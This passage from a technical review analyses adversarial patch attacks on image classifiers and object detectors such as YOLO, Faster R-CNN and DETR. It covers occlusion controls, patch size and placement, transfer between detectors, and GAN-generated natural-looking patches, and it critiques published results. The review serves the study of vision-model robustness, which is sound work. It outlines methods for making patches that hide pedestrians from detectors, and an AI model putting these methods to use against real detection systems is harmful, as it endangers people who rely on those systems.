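To test their ObjectSeeker defence, Xiang and colleagues sorted patch locations into three groups. An over-patch overlaps the object's bounding box, a far-patch is more than a tenth of the image's height or width away from the object, and a close-patch is anywhere in between. For each group, they calculated the share of objects whose detection the defence could guarantee against any square patch covering 1% of the image. With the detector YOLOR on PASCAL VOC, the share was 58.9% for far-patches, 46.7% for close-patches and 18.0% for over-patches.

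Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image gradually lowered the guarantee for patches placed over the object but barely changed it for the other locations. These figures are for a defended detector, so they do not show how often attacks succeed against an undefended one. Part of the gap between locations arises because a patch over a small object can hide it completely, leaving nothing to detect. Even a square patch with 1% of the image's area is a tenth of the image wide, which is enough to do this.

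### Covering an object or attacking the model

A patch can lower a model's accuracy just by covering part of the object. To measure this, researchers paste a neutral patch (plain grey, plain white or random noise) of the same size in the same place. Only the additional drop in accuracy from the adversarial patch is evidence that its pattern fools the model.

In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran these controls for over-patches on eight detectors, using the INRIA pedestrian photographs. The table shows five of the detectors. As in the TriPatch tests, mAP without a patch is 100. The last column gives the result for Thys and colleagues' method, with a separate patch computed on each detector.

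| mAP | Grey | Noise | White | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 | 5.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 13.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 80.1 | 13.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 8.6 |
| SSD (one-stage) | 72.1 | 72.9 | 69.4 | 15.1 |

The choice of neutral patch made little difference. The grey patch lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 38 points and YOLOv5's by only 18, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that a plain patch degrades Faster R-CNN more than YOLO.

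Which detector looks more vulnerable depends on how we correct for the effect of covering. If we subtract the loss caused by the grey patch, the computed pattern lowered YOLOv5's score by a further 68 points and Faster R-CNN's by 53, so YOLOv5 looks more vulnerable. If we instead measure the further loss as a share of the score that remained with the grey patch, it was 84% for YOLOv5 and 86% for Faster R-CNN, so they look about equally vulnerable. The second calculation seems fairer, because the pattern can only remove what the grey patch has left.

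When a computed patch resembles a real object, a grey square is not a sufficient control, because the resemblance alone might fool the detector. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019), the patches came to resemble faces, even when the search started from a picture of something else. The researchers therefore also tested a picture of a real face in the patch's place. Neither the real face nor random noise fooled the detectors.

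Woo and Lee measured how much patches lowered a car's objectness. On the roof, a random patch lowered it by 29% and a computed one by 73%, a difference of 44 points. For close-patches, which were strips on three sides of the car, the difference was 65 points, so the computed pattern added more beside the car than on top of it. However, the printed strips had a total area of 1.9 square metres, against 1.0 for the roof patch. If the digital versions had similar proportions, the strips also had the advantage of being larger.

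Occlusion does not matter when the patch is far from the object. In Saha and colleagues' off-object test, neutral patches hardly changed mAP. Leaving out a neutral-patch control is therefore a serious flaw in a study that places patches over the object, but a minor one in a study that places them far from it.

### Size and position during the search

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, built the control into their success rate. They computed universal patches that lower the objectness of every box YOLOv3 finds in COCO photographs. The same patch may lie over one object and far from another. For each image they calculated

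max(0, 1 − N_patch / N_white),

where N_patch is the number of objects detected with the computed patch and N_white the number with a white patch in the same place. They then averaged over all images. If YOLOv3 finds ten objects in the clean image, six with the white patch and three with the computed one, the rate is 50%, not 70%.

This measure has a small upward bias. If the patch happens to remove a box from an image, the average rises, but if it happens to add one, the image counts as zero, so even a useless patch could score somewhat above zero.

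They tried seven patch sizes on YOLOv3, from 20 to 140 pixels a side. Patches smaller than 60 pixels a side, the size that covers 2.1% of the image, never passed 50% success. The success rate exceeded 90% at 100 pixels, and larger patches gained little. Brown and colleagues' classifier patches had also improved with size, but DPatch's size test showed little because mAP was already close to zero at the smallest size. The YOLOv3 results come from only eight test images, so the overall trend is more credible than the exact success rates.

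Starting the patch as black, white, grey or either of two kinds of random noise led to similar success rates, though the search was faster with one kind of noise. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also repeated the search with ten different random seeds, which patch studies rarely do, and the success rate varied by up to 3.75 points.

The patch's position during the search mattered far more. The experiments compared a patch fixed at the centre, one placed inside a window that grew outwards from the centre, and one placed at random from the start. For the two moving patches, the experiments also tested giving each image in a batch its own patch position.

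| Position during the search | Same position for the whole batch | Different position for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the centre | 18.2% | not applicable |
| Growing window | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Random | 72.1% | 73.5% |

The fixed patch reached 95% when tested exactly where it was trained, but moving it by as little as one pixel lowered the rate to about 18%. Compared with the fixed patch, random placement lowered the rate by 23 points at that position and raised it by more than 50 points everywhere else. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also attribute an improvement to variation within batches, but the differences of 0.9 and 1.4 points are hard to distinguish from the effect of the seed, even when averaged over five runs each.

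Karmon and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity to one-pixel shifts in image-specific patches, so averaging over thousands of images does not remove it. It also occurs in YOLOv3, which has no token grid, so it does not depend on a vision transformer's grid. It may occur because YOLOv3 shrinks the image in fixed steps, and a one-pixel shift changes how the pattern lines up with those steps.

Patches against robot controllers are also sensitive to position. *TAPDreamer* (2026) tested patches in four corners of a robot's camera view, over 40 simulated tasks with 50 trials each. Patches computed for a given corner worked there, but a patch computed for the upper left corner did not transfer directly to another corner. Random patches of the same size had little effect.

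A universal patch becomes less effective as it has to work under more conditions. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues also varied the patch's colours, angle and size (60 to 120 pixels), the success rate fell to 56.1% with random placement and 35.8% with the growing window. The two methods had performed almost equally before these variations were added.

Image-specific patches need much less area than universal ones. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, fitted a patch to each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and placed it near the border to avoid the main object. Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 11.0% with patches covering 2% of the image, to 2.8% with 3% and to 0.8% with 4%. They could not test universal toaster patches covering 10% in the same way, because a patch that large at a random place would have hidden too much of the object. They instead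 used 1,000 examples on which the attack had already succeeded, so the resulting accuracy of 0% does not measure how often the attack succeeds.

Zheng and colleagues found that defences locate larger patches more easily but protect the detector less well against them. The protection is probably weaker because blanking out a large patch still leaves the object covered. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested larger patches on a Faster R-CNN that limits the strength of internal features. The detector's AP stayed above 60% against patches made without regard to the defence, but dropped quickly as patches computed to defeat the defence grew larger. Once the edges of these patches were 1.5 times the original length (2.25 times the area), the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

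### Choosing the best place in each image

An attacker can choose where to place a universal patch after making it. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved published universal patches across ImageNet photographs in two-pixel steps and recorded ResNet-50's output. The first release contains about 100 million of the 19 billion predictions needed to cover every combination they list, although they describe the benchmark as exhaustive.

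A "plate" patch covering 5% of the image changed the label of 39% of correctly classified photographs when placed at random. In 84% of them, at least one position worked. Even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels worked in at least one position in 69% of photographs. Kimhi and colleagues give the size of this smaller patch as 2% of the image, but it is 0.2%.

These results have no neutral control, which is a serious omission here. A search over thousands of positions will find the one spot where covering a few pixels changes an uncertain prediction, and a grey square might often have the same effect. This doubt also applies to their shortcut, which uses a segmentation model to find where the patch covers most of the object. The shortcut raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, but hiding the object might explain the gain.

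Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020), in *Object Hider*, chose patch locations in two ways for a competition to hide objects from detectors. The first method uses a variant of Grad-CAM to compute heatmaps from several layers for each detected box, adjusts for the size of the box, adds up the heatmaps and puts patches in the hottest regions. The second, a consensus method, attacks each detector with changes anywhere in the image, finds the squares where the changes are largest, and keeps those that rank highest when results are summed across detectors.

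The competition's score rewarded both hidden boxes and small patches. For each image and detector, it was

(2 − changed pixels / 5,000) × (share of boxes removed).

An attack that uses 2,500 pixels to remove every box scores 1.5, and one that uses 1,000 pixels to remove half of them scores 0.9. The heatmap method reached a total of 1,390 and the consensus method 1,507. Zhao and colleagues then thinned the patches into grids, tried three sizes and combined the results, which raised the totals to 2,713 and 3,071. Adapting the patch's size and density gained far more than changing the placement method. The comparison does not include random placement, so it does not show how much either method gains from choosing locations.

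PatchBandit, the method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, searches for a patch's pattern, placement and size together, using only the detector's output scores. It chooses a grid cell for the patch based on features such as overlap with an object and local texture, tries small random changes to the pattern, and moves towards those that lower the score of the detector's top class. When progress stalls, it enlarges the patch. An attack counts as successful only if the confidence in that class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower.

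| Strict success | PatchBandit | Median area | No learned placement | Fixed size, 3.7% | Fixed size, 14.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 78.9% | 48.2% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% | 61.3% | 36.0% | 55.4% |

Quadrupling the area of a fixed-size patch raised success by 13 to 23 points. Learned placement did not raise success, but it halved the median number of queries on Faster R-CNN. The table lists a confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which cannot be typical if nine in ten attacks achieved the required drop of 0.25. The column may instead show the remaining confidence.

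This experiment again has no grey patch as a control, and a patch covering 8.3% of the image can hide much of an object, so some of the successes may come from occlusion alone. The 77.5% success rate counts objects the detector relabelled, such as a bicycle detected as a motorbike, as well as objects it no longer detected.

PatchBandit fits each patch to one image, so its median area of 8.3% is not the area a universal patch would need for the same success. It also works without gradients, so 8.3% is not a lower limit. Using gradients, Pavlitskaya and colleagues made a universal patch that covered 5.8% of the image. Placed at random positions, it reduced detections by an average of 72% compared with a white patch.

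## Transfer experiments: other models, datasets and detectors

PatchBandit improves a patch by querying the attacked detector, and a large number of queries can expose the attacker. An attacker can instead compute the patch on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the attacked model. The attacked model may be closely related to the surrogate, such as another version of YOLO or the same network with retrained weights. It may also have a different architecture, as when a patch computed on YOLO is used against Faster R-CNN. The images may come from another dataset, or a patch made for a classifier may be used against a detector. Many experiments change two of these conditions at once, so a failure is hard to attribute to either one.

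### Why a patch overfits its surrogate

Searching for a patch is like training a model whose parameters are the patch's pixels. A colour patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 adjustable values, enough for the patch to exploit quirks of the surrogate that no other model shares. Averaging over many photographs during the search does not prevent this, because every photograph passes through the same network.

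In T-SEA, Huang and colleagues relate this to a standard result about overfitting. With probability 1 − σ,

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √( (log c + log(1/σ)) / N ),

where c measures the complexity of what the search can produce and N is the number of training cases. For a patch, they treat a case as a combination of an image and a model. An attacker can therefore narrow the gap by adding images or models, or by making the patch less complex. The formula is only a motivation for their method, because slightly altered copies of one detector are not independent samples of all detectors.

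The most direct remedy is an ensemble, in which the search minimizes the summed loss of several surrogates. T-SEA imitates an ensemble with a single surrogate. It varies the images through small crops, rotations and colour changes, and it varies the network through ShakeDrop. This method changes residual blocks, groups of layers that add their output F(z) to their input z. The block's output becomes

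z + k · F(z),

where k is 1 half of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 2. T-SEA also limits the patch's complexity with cutout, which covers a random square of the patch with grey in 90% of cases. The square's sides are 40% as long as the patch's, so no single region can carry the whole attack.

Huang and colleagues tested these changes on INRIA pedestrian images, with YOLOv5 as the surrogate and seven other detectors as targets. Without a patch, mAP is again 100.

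| Added to the search | mAP, YOLOv5 | Average mAP, seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| Varied images | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| Cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| All three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

Varying the images weakened the attack on YOLOv5 but strengthened it on the other detectors, which is consistent with less overfitting. Cutout strengthened the attack on YOLOv5 and the other detectors, so it probably also improved the search itself.

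Ordinary tuning matters at least as much. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, the method of Thys and colleagues reduced the other detectors' average mAP to 36.46. Changing only the learning-rate schedule and the size of the patch during training lowered this to 16.59, and the three additions lowered it further to 9.16. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came from tuning. The gains in the table above may also be partly due to tuning, because its first row is labelled as the tuned method but repeats the untuned method's figures. In another test on YOLOv5, changing only the optimization algorithm reduced the average from 48.25 to 32.93. Poor transfer can therefore result from poor optimization rather than a real difference between models.

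Other attacks target the features inside the network instead of its final scores, on the assumption that different models compute similar features. One such attack, OSFD, weakens the features that matter most to a detector and amplifies those around them. It changes the whole image rather than adding a patch, but it transferred best of the four attacks that Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) compared in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*.

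### Classifier patches on unfamiliar networks

Brown and colleagues tested transfer in 2017 on a single held-out classifier. In *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), Pintor, Angioni and colleagues extended the test to 127 networks. They computed ten patches, which Kumar and Agarwal later borrowed, on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together. Each patch has a different target class and covers 5% of the image. They used only 20 photographs to compute each patch, with random shifts and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, and tested on 5,000 others. The table shows some of the networks.

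| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy with patch | Target ranked first | Target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (surrogate) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-18 (surrogate) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained against faint noise | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

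ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet are equally accurate on clean images, but the patch produced its target label almost five times as often on ResNet-18. On GoogLeNet, the target still reached the top five in about a third of the images, so the patch pushed the model towards the target, but usually not far enough to change the label to it. On the ResNet-50 in the last row, the patch hardly increased predictions of the target, but accuracy still fell by more than 15 percentage points.

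Part of that fall comes from the patch covering some of the photograph, so Pintor and colleagues also pasted random patches into the images. Accuracy with a random patch was almost a linear function of clean accuracy. The relation was weaker for the computed patches, so their pattern harmed some networks more than clean accuracy would predict. Larger or newer surrogates might give patches that transfer better. Kumar and Agarwal later tested the same patches and reported low success rates for the three surrogates. These rates nearly match Pintor and colleagues' rates for the target label, so Kumar and Agarwal presumably counted only predictions of that label as successes.

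Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, tried to start the search from a better patch. They attacked networks that recognize 200 kinds of grocery product, using a patch that covers 0.4% of the image. They combined textures from photographs that were hard for the surrogate to classify, and used the most influential part as the initial patch. They then optimized it on prototypes, which are synthetic images that the surrogate assigns very strongly to one product.

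This patch reduced the accuracy of the surrogate, ResNet-152, to 5.4%, compared with 19.8% for the best of three older methods. When the search started from a white square instead of the texture, accuracy was 17.7%. In Pavlitskaya and colleagues' work on YOLOv3, by contrast, the starting pattern made little difference. When Liu and colleagues optimized the patch on 100 of the 200 products and tested it on unseen products, accuracy was still only 7.2%.

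Transfer depended strongly on the attacked network. Accuracy was 22.2% on ResNet-101, a close relative of the surrogate, compared with 51.3% for the best older method. On AlexNet it was 31.7%, compared with 49.4%. On VGG-16 it was 73.7%, almost the same as the 73.8% for Brown and colleagues' method. The results for these three networks do not include accuracy on clean images or with a white patch, so it is unclear whether the patch lowered VGG-16's accuracy at all.

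In a small physical test, Liu and colleagues photographed four products with and without a printed patch and submitted the pictures to two shopping platforms. Accuracy fell from 100% to 56% on one and from 95% to 55% on the other. They did not test a plain sticker, which might also have caused some errors.

### How to read a cross-detector matrix

Wu and colleagues tested each of their patches on every detector in their study. In this excerpt from their results, each row is a patch, each column is an attacked detector, and each value is the AP for people in COCO photographs.

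| Patch computed on | Faster R-CNN, one feature map | Faster R-CNN, feature pyramid | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, one feature map | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, feature pyramid | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Random noise | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |

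The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the white-box results, and the other cells in the first four rows measure transfer. Comparing these cells with the "no patch" row exaggerates transfer, because part of the drop in AP comes from covering people. For example, the patch from the one-map Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's AP by 24 points, from 81.6 to 57.6, but noise alone lowered it by 11.6 points, almost half as much.

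As with T-SEA's grey patches, one can isolate the computed pattern by calculating how much of the AP left by the noise patch it removed:

1 − (AP with computed patch) / (AP with noise patch).

The same patch removed 18% of the AP (1 − 57.6 / 70.0). The YOLOv2 patch removed 74% on YOLOv3, almost as much as the 75% removed by YOLOv3's own patch, and 60% and 64% on the two versions of Faster R-CNN. A weak result can depend on the choice of control. The patch that removed 18% removed only 12% when measured against YOLOv3's AP of 65.6 with a grey patch.

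Patches from YOLO transferred to Faster R-CNN better than patches from Faster R-CNN transferred to YOLOv3. This asymmetry may be partly due to resolution, because Wu and colleagues computed the Faster R-CNN patches on images whose shorter side was 250 pixels and tested that detector at 800, whereas YOLO always received images of 640 by 640.

They also retrained each detector from scratch, so that only the weights changed, and report that all patches transferred well to the retrained copies. This is true of YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, but the YOLOv3 patch left its retrained copy with an AP of 36.1, about twice the 17.8 on the original. The YOLOv2 patch lowered that copy's AP further, to 25.7. A patch can thus overfit one set of weights so much that a patch trained on an older architecture works better against a retrained copy of the same detector.

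Their ensembles helped less than the theory suggests. A patch computed on YOLOv2 and the feature-pyramid Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 with an AP of 39.0, compared with 18.1 for the patch computed on YOLOv2 alone. On the one-map Faster R-CNN, which neither patch was computed on, adding the second surrogate only lowered AP from 21.1 to 20.0. Because one patch has to work against all the surrogates, a poor surrogate can apparently weaken what a good one contributes.

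### Which surrogates work best

Huang and colleagues computed a patch on each of eight detectors in turn and tested it on the other seven.

| Surrogate | Average mAP on the others, Thys and colleagues' method | Average mAP on the others, T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.46 | 9.16 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.19 | 40.28 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.83 | 47.93 |
| YOLOv4 | 36.17 | 14.18 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 55.90 | 42.35 |
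| YOLOv5 | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.75 | 10.91 |
| SSD | 51.61 | 19.29 |

The eight detectors averaged about 75 with noise patches, so even the weakest surrogates produced some transfer. YOLOv2 was a good surrogate, as Wu and colleagues also found. Faster R-CNN was the best surrogate with the older method, which contradicts their results. Wu and colleagues attacked only the objectness scores of Faster R-CNN's first stage and used smaller images, so the method of attacking a surrogate seems to matter as much as the choice of surrogate.

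The averages also allow a rough test of model size, since two of the surrogates are smaller versions of others. Each row leaves out a different detector, so a fair comparison within each pair uses only the six detectors outside it. With the older method, patches from the larger model lowered mAP more in both pairs. The other six detectors averaged 58.2 mAP against patches from YOLOv3 and 61.1 against patches from its tiny version, a gap of 2.9 points. For YOLOv4 and its tiny version, the averages were 37.7 and 54.1, a gap of 16.4 points.

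Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, tested the effect of detector size more thoroughly. They computed ten patches on each of 28 detectors, which reduces the influence of chance in any single search, and tried all 280 patches on all 28. The detectors came from YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and the transformer-based RT-DETR. They optimized the patches on INRIA pedestrian images and tested them on both INRIA and COCO.

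Patches trained on larger models usually transferred better than those trained on smaller models of the same family, but size predicted transfer less reliably across families. The larger versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 produced the most transferable patches and were also the most resistant to patches from other families. YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest versions of YOLOv8 produced the least transferable patches. Bayer and colleagues present these results as heat maps without numbers, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

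Patches from most other families were more effective against YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR than each detector's own patches were. A white-box search should at least match a patch made for another detector, so the searches on these two had evidently missed much stronger patches. The poor transfer from these two families may therefore be due more to the loss, which minimized the highest class score, than to their architectures.

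Bayer and colleagues used grey patches as controls and found, unexpectedly, that all 28 detectors were unusually sensitive to a medium grey, which developers often use to fill empty areas of training images. They suspect that this practice causes the sensitivity. If so, a medium-grey control does more than hide part of the object, and a noise patch or several shades of grey would be a safer comparison.

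### Two attacks from 2026

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present AdvAD in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They computed the patch on INRIA pedestrian images using an ensemble of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on COCO and PASCAL VOC. SSD was the only detector they tested that was not in the ensemble.

| mAP for SSD | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
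|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 56.19 | 47.16 |
| Thys and colleagues' method | 37.47 | 28.84 |
| T-SEA | 40.06 | 32.78 |
| AdvAD | 32.08 | 26.31 |

AdvAD improved on the 2019 method by 5.4 points on COCO and 2.5 on VOC. But the two older patches were made with YOLOv5 as the only surrogate, so the gain may be due to AdvAD's extra surrogate rather than anything new in its method. An extra surrogate does not always help. In another test, a patch made with YOLOv5 and SSD left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 33.87, no better than the 33.57 for the 2019 method with YOLOv5 alone.

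AdvAD's main new component is a weight for each surrogate, which the search adjusts. In the printed formula, each weight falls in proportion to that surrogate's loss, so the detector that the patch fools least gets less weight. X-Transfer, the attack on CLIP encoders, does the opposite and gives preference to encoders that are harder to fool. Leaving out the adaptive weights raised SSD's mAP on COCO by only 0.1, too little to be meaningful. Leaving out cutout raised it by 1.0, while leaving out the classification loss lowered it to 30.29, making the attack stronger. Zhu and colleagues describe AdvAD as using gradients from internal features, but their loss contains only the detectors' outputs and a smoothness term.

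TriPatch, the pedestrian attack by Yan and colleagues, uses one surrogate at a time. They tested patches from eight detectors on all eight, but their table and text are inconsistent about which axis shows the surrogates. On one reading, a YOLOv2 patch lowers Faster R-CNN's mAP on INRIA to 1.15, far below the 28.40 achieved by Faster R-CNN's own patch. On the other, 1.15 is YOLOv2's mAP under a Faster R-CNN patch and YOLOv2 is very easy to fool, which seems more plausible. On either reading, mAP averaged 16.4 when surrogate and target differed and 10.4 when they were the same, so the patches transferred well, although there is no noise patch to show how much of the effect comes from covering people.

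The comparison of TriPatch with older methods covers only white-box attacks, so how much it improves on them in transfer is unknown. The white-box results listed for T-SEA are also much weaker than those in its original paper. Yan and colleagues list an mAP of 31.16 for T-SEA on Faster R-CNN and 8.76 on YOLOv5, whereas Huang and colleagues reported 3.08 and 1.37. TriPatch's mAP is 28.40 on Faster R-CNN and 6.19 on YOLOv5, so it would be the weaker attack on both detectors if compared with the original T-SEA figures.

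### Other datasets, and from classifiers to detectors

A patch can lose more of its effect on a new dataset than on a new detector. Huang and colleagues optimized a T-SEA patch against YOLOv5 using images from INRIA, and it reduced YOLOv5's mAP on that dataset to 1.37. With the same patch, other detectors averaged 19.59 on INRIA, while YOLOv5 scored 37.28 on images of people from COCO and 38.71 on security-camera footage. The patch may have transferred poorly across datasets because INRIA shows mostly full-length pedestrians, while people in the other datasets vary more in size and pose.

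Absolute losses are not comparable across datasets. Bayer and colleagues found that noise patches had a negligible effect on INRIA but a much larger one on COCO, where the scenes are more complex, so some of the damage on COCO comes from the patch covering people. The surrogates still ranked in much the same order on both datasets.

The attacked detectors in these studies often share training data with the surrogate. Bayer and colleagues cite earlier work on whole-image attacks suggesting that transfer improves as two detectors' training sets overlap more. Their own 28 detectors were all trained on COCO, so their results may overstate how well patches transfer. Wu and colleagues tested patches made with COCO-trained detectors on detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. The patches still worked, and the VOC-trained detectors were less robust than the COCO-trained ones.

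Transfer from classifiers to detectors has much weaker support. Wu and colleagues cite a test in which Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 reliably recognized altered stop signs that had fooled classifiers. Classifier patches also had only a small effect in Kumar and Agarwal's detector test. Both tests used patterns that target a classifier's output scores. Many detectors use a classification network such as ResNet-50 to compute their features, so a patch that disturbed those features might transfer more easily.

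### Do patches transfer to transformer detectors?

Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers. They excluded patches and compared attacks that change the whole image, including OSFD and two that mainly change predicted labels, CAA and EBAD. The surrogates were YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and a Mask R-CNN that computes its features with the Swin transformer. The table shows the relative fall in mAP for three detectors used only as targets.

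| Attack and surrogate | YOLOX (convolutional) | DETR with ResNet-50 | DINO with Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | 10.6% | 54.7% | 3.8% |
| EBAD, YOLOv3 | 12.1% | 53.9% | 4.5% |
| OSFD, YOLOv3 | 84.3% | 89.5% | 27.3% |
| OSFD, Mask R-CNN with Swin | 76.1% | 89.8% | 40.2% |

The conclusion fits DINO, a recent detector in the DETR family, but not DETR itself, which lost about 90% of its mAP under OSFD. YOLOX has no transformer, yet it resisted CAA and EBAD far better than DETR. So using a transformer for detection is not enough to stop attacks from transferring. DINO's advantage may come from its Swin backbone, its higher accuracy or its newer training methods. The backbone probably contributes, because OSFD did more damage to DINO when the surrogate also used Swin.

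Patch studies suggest a weaker version of the claim, that some transformer detectors are harder to attack with patches trained on convolutional surrogates. In Bayer and colleagues' tests, RT-DETR was more resistant than YOLO-NAS to patches trained on YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, but patches trained on other detectors still affected it more than patches trained on RT-DETR itself. A DETR-type detector also did better in the black-box tests in *Patch of Invisibility*. T-SEA and AdvAD tested no transformer detectors, and Huang and colleagues note that ShakeDrop cannot be applied to them directly. None of these studies tested the combination of DINO and Swin on which Winter and colleagues' conclusion mainly rests.

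## Natural-looking patches made with generative models, and how people rate them

Most of the patches described so far are garish abstract patterns because researchers optimized their pixels only to fool a model. Such a pattern may hide a person from a detector but still be very noticeable to people nearby. Brown and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by penalizing a patch's differences from an existing picture, which let them disguise it as tie-dye. Later researchers have used generative models, which can generate new pictures that look like photographs.

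### Searching a generator's inputs instead of pixels

A generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code z, into a picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), it learns to do this in competition with a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. An attacker can freeze a trained generator G, write the patch as P = G(z), and look for the z that minimizes

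E [ L( A(G(z), x, t) ) ],

where A is the patch application operator and L the loss computed from the detector's output. The gradient now goes one step further than in an ordinary patch search, from the detector's output to the pixels and from the pixels to z.

In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) used this method to hide people from detectors. Their main generator, BigGAN, turns 120 numbers into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which has 49,152 values. The search therefore has about 400 times fewer values to adjust, and it can produce almost none of the noisy patterns that an ordinary search could. They set BigGAN's class input to "dog". Their loss is the highest product of objectness and "person" probability in each image, plus a smoothness penalty.

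A generator can still produce unrealistic pictures if z moves far from the values it saw in training. BigGAN's training codes came from a standard normal distribution, in which about 95% of numbers lie between −2 and 2. Hu and colleagues therefore clip each number in z after every step:

z ← clip( z − η · gradient, −τ, τ ).

The limit τ caps the size of each number in the code that the generator turns into a patch. With τ = 2, a step that would take a number from 1.8 to 2.3 stops at 2. A small τ keeps the patch close to pictures that the generator draws well, and a large τ lets the search cover a wider range of patches. Hu and colleagues made five patches from codes with different largest values. The patches from codes with larger maximums lowered the detector's mAP more, but ten people ranked them as less natural.

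In most of their experiments, however, τ was 50. Fewer than one in a hundred random codes of 120 numbers would contain any value beyond 4, so this limit allows codes far outside the training range. The realism of the main patches must have come largely from the generator and the starting code. *AdvART* criticizes this dependence on the starting code, showing that different codes lead to very different patches and arguing that some never come to look natural.

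Hu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the detector's training on many natural pictures, which teaches it to ignore most of their variation and so leaves a more natural patch less to exploit. A simpler explanation is that any restriction on the search usually weakens the result. But the number of adjustable values can't be the only factor. StyleGAN2, which generated anime faces from a code of 512 numbers, produced patches that left YOLOv4-tiny with an mAP of 34 to 40, while BigGAN's patches left it with 8.7 for the dog and 25.2 for a peacock. The subject of the picture evidently matters too, and an anime face may even count as evidence for a person.

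The small search space also seems to make it harder to find a patch that still works when the viewpoint changes. The mAP of 8.7 is for a patch that directly faces the camera. When Hu and colleagues tested with all their transformations at once, including rotation, shifts, blur and partial covering, mAP was 63.4. Using the same transformations during the search lowered it only to 60.4. A plain grey patch gave 64.7 without any transformations.

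### PS-GAN: training the generator to attack

*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection (2022)* distinguishes attacks that use a pretrained generator from those that train a GAN for the attack. Its examples of the first include Hu and colleagues' method and TnT, which searches the outputs of a flower-image generator for patches that fool a classifier.

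PS-GAN belongs to the other group. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, trained a generator that takes an ordinary picture δ, such as a scrawl, and returns a slightly altered version G(δ). Training minimizes

L_GAN + λ · ‖G(δ) − δ‖ + γ · log P(true label).

The first term rewards patched images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from clean ones. The second keeps the patch close to the original scrawl, and the third lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. A larger λ favours realism over attack strength. For each image, the method uses Grad-CAM to place the patch where the classifier is most sensitive.

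Liu and colleagues put patches that looked like scrawls on traffic signs, and patches that showed apples, oranges and baseballs on photographs from four ImageNet classes. The patches covered about 1.6% of the image.

| Classifier accuracy | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Original scrawl or picture | 85.6% | 67.6% |
| PS-GAN, strong limit on changes | 12.5% | 25.0% |
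| PS-GAN, weak limit on changes | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| Karmon and colleagues' method | 3.1% | 4.7% |

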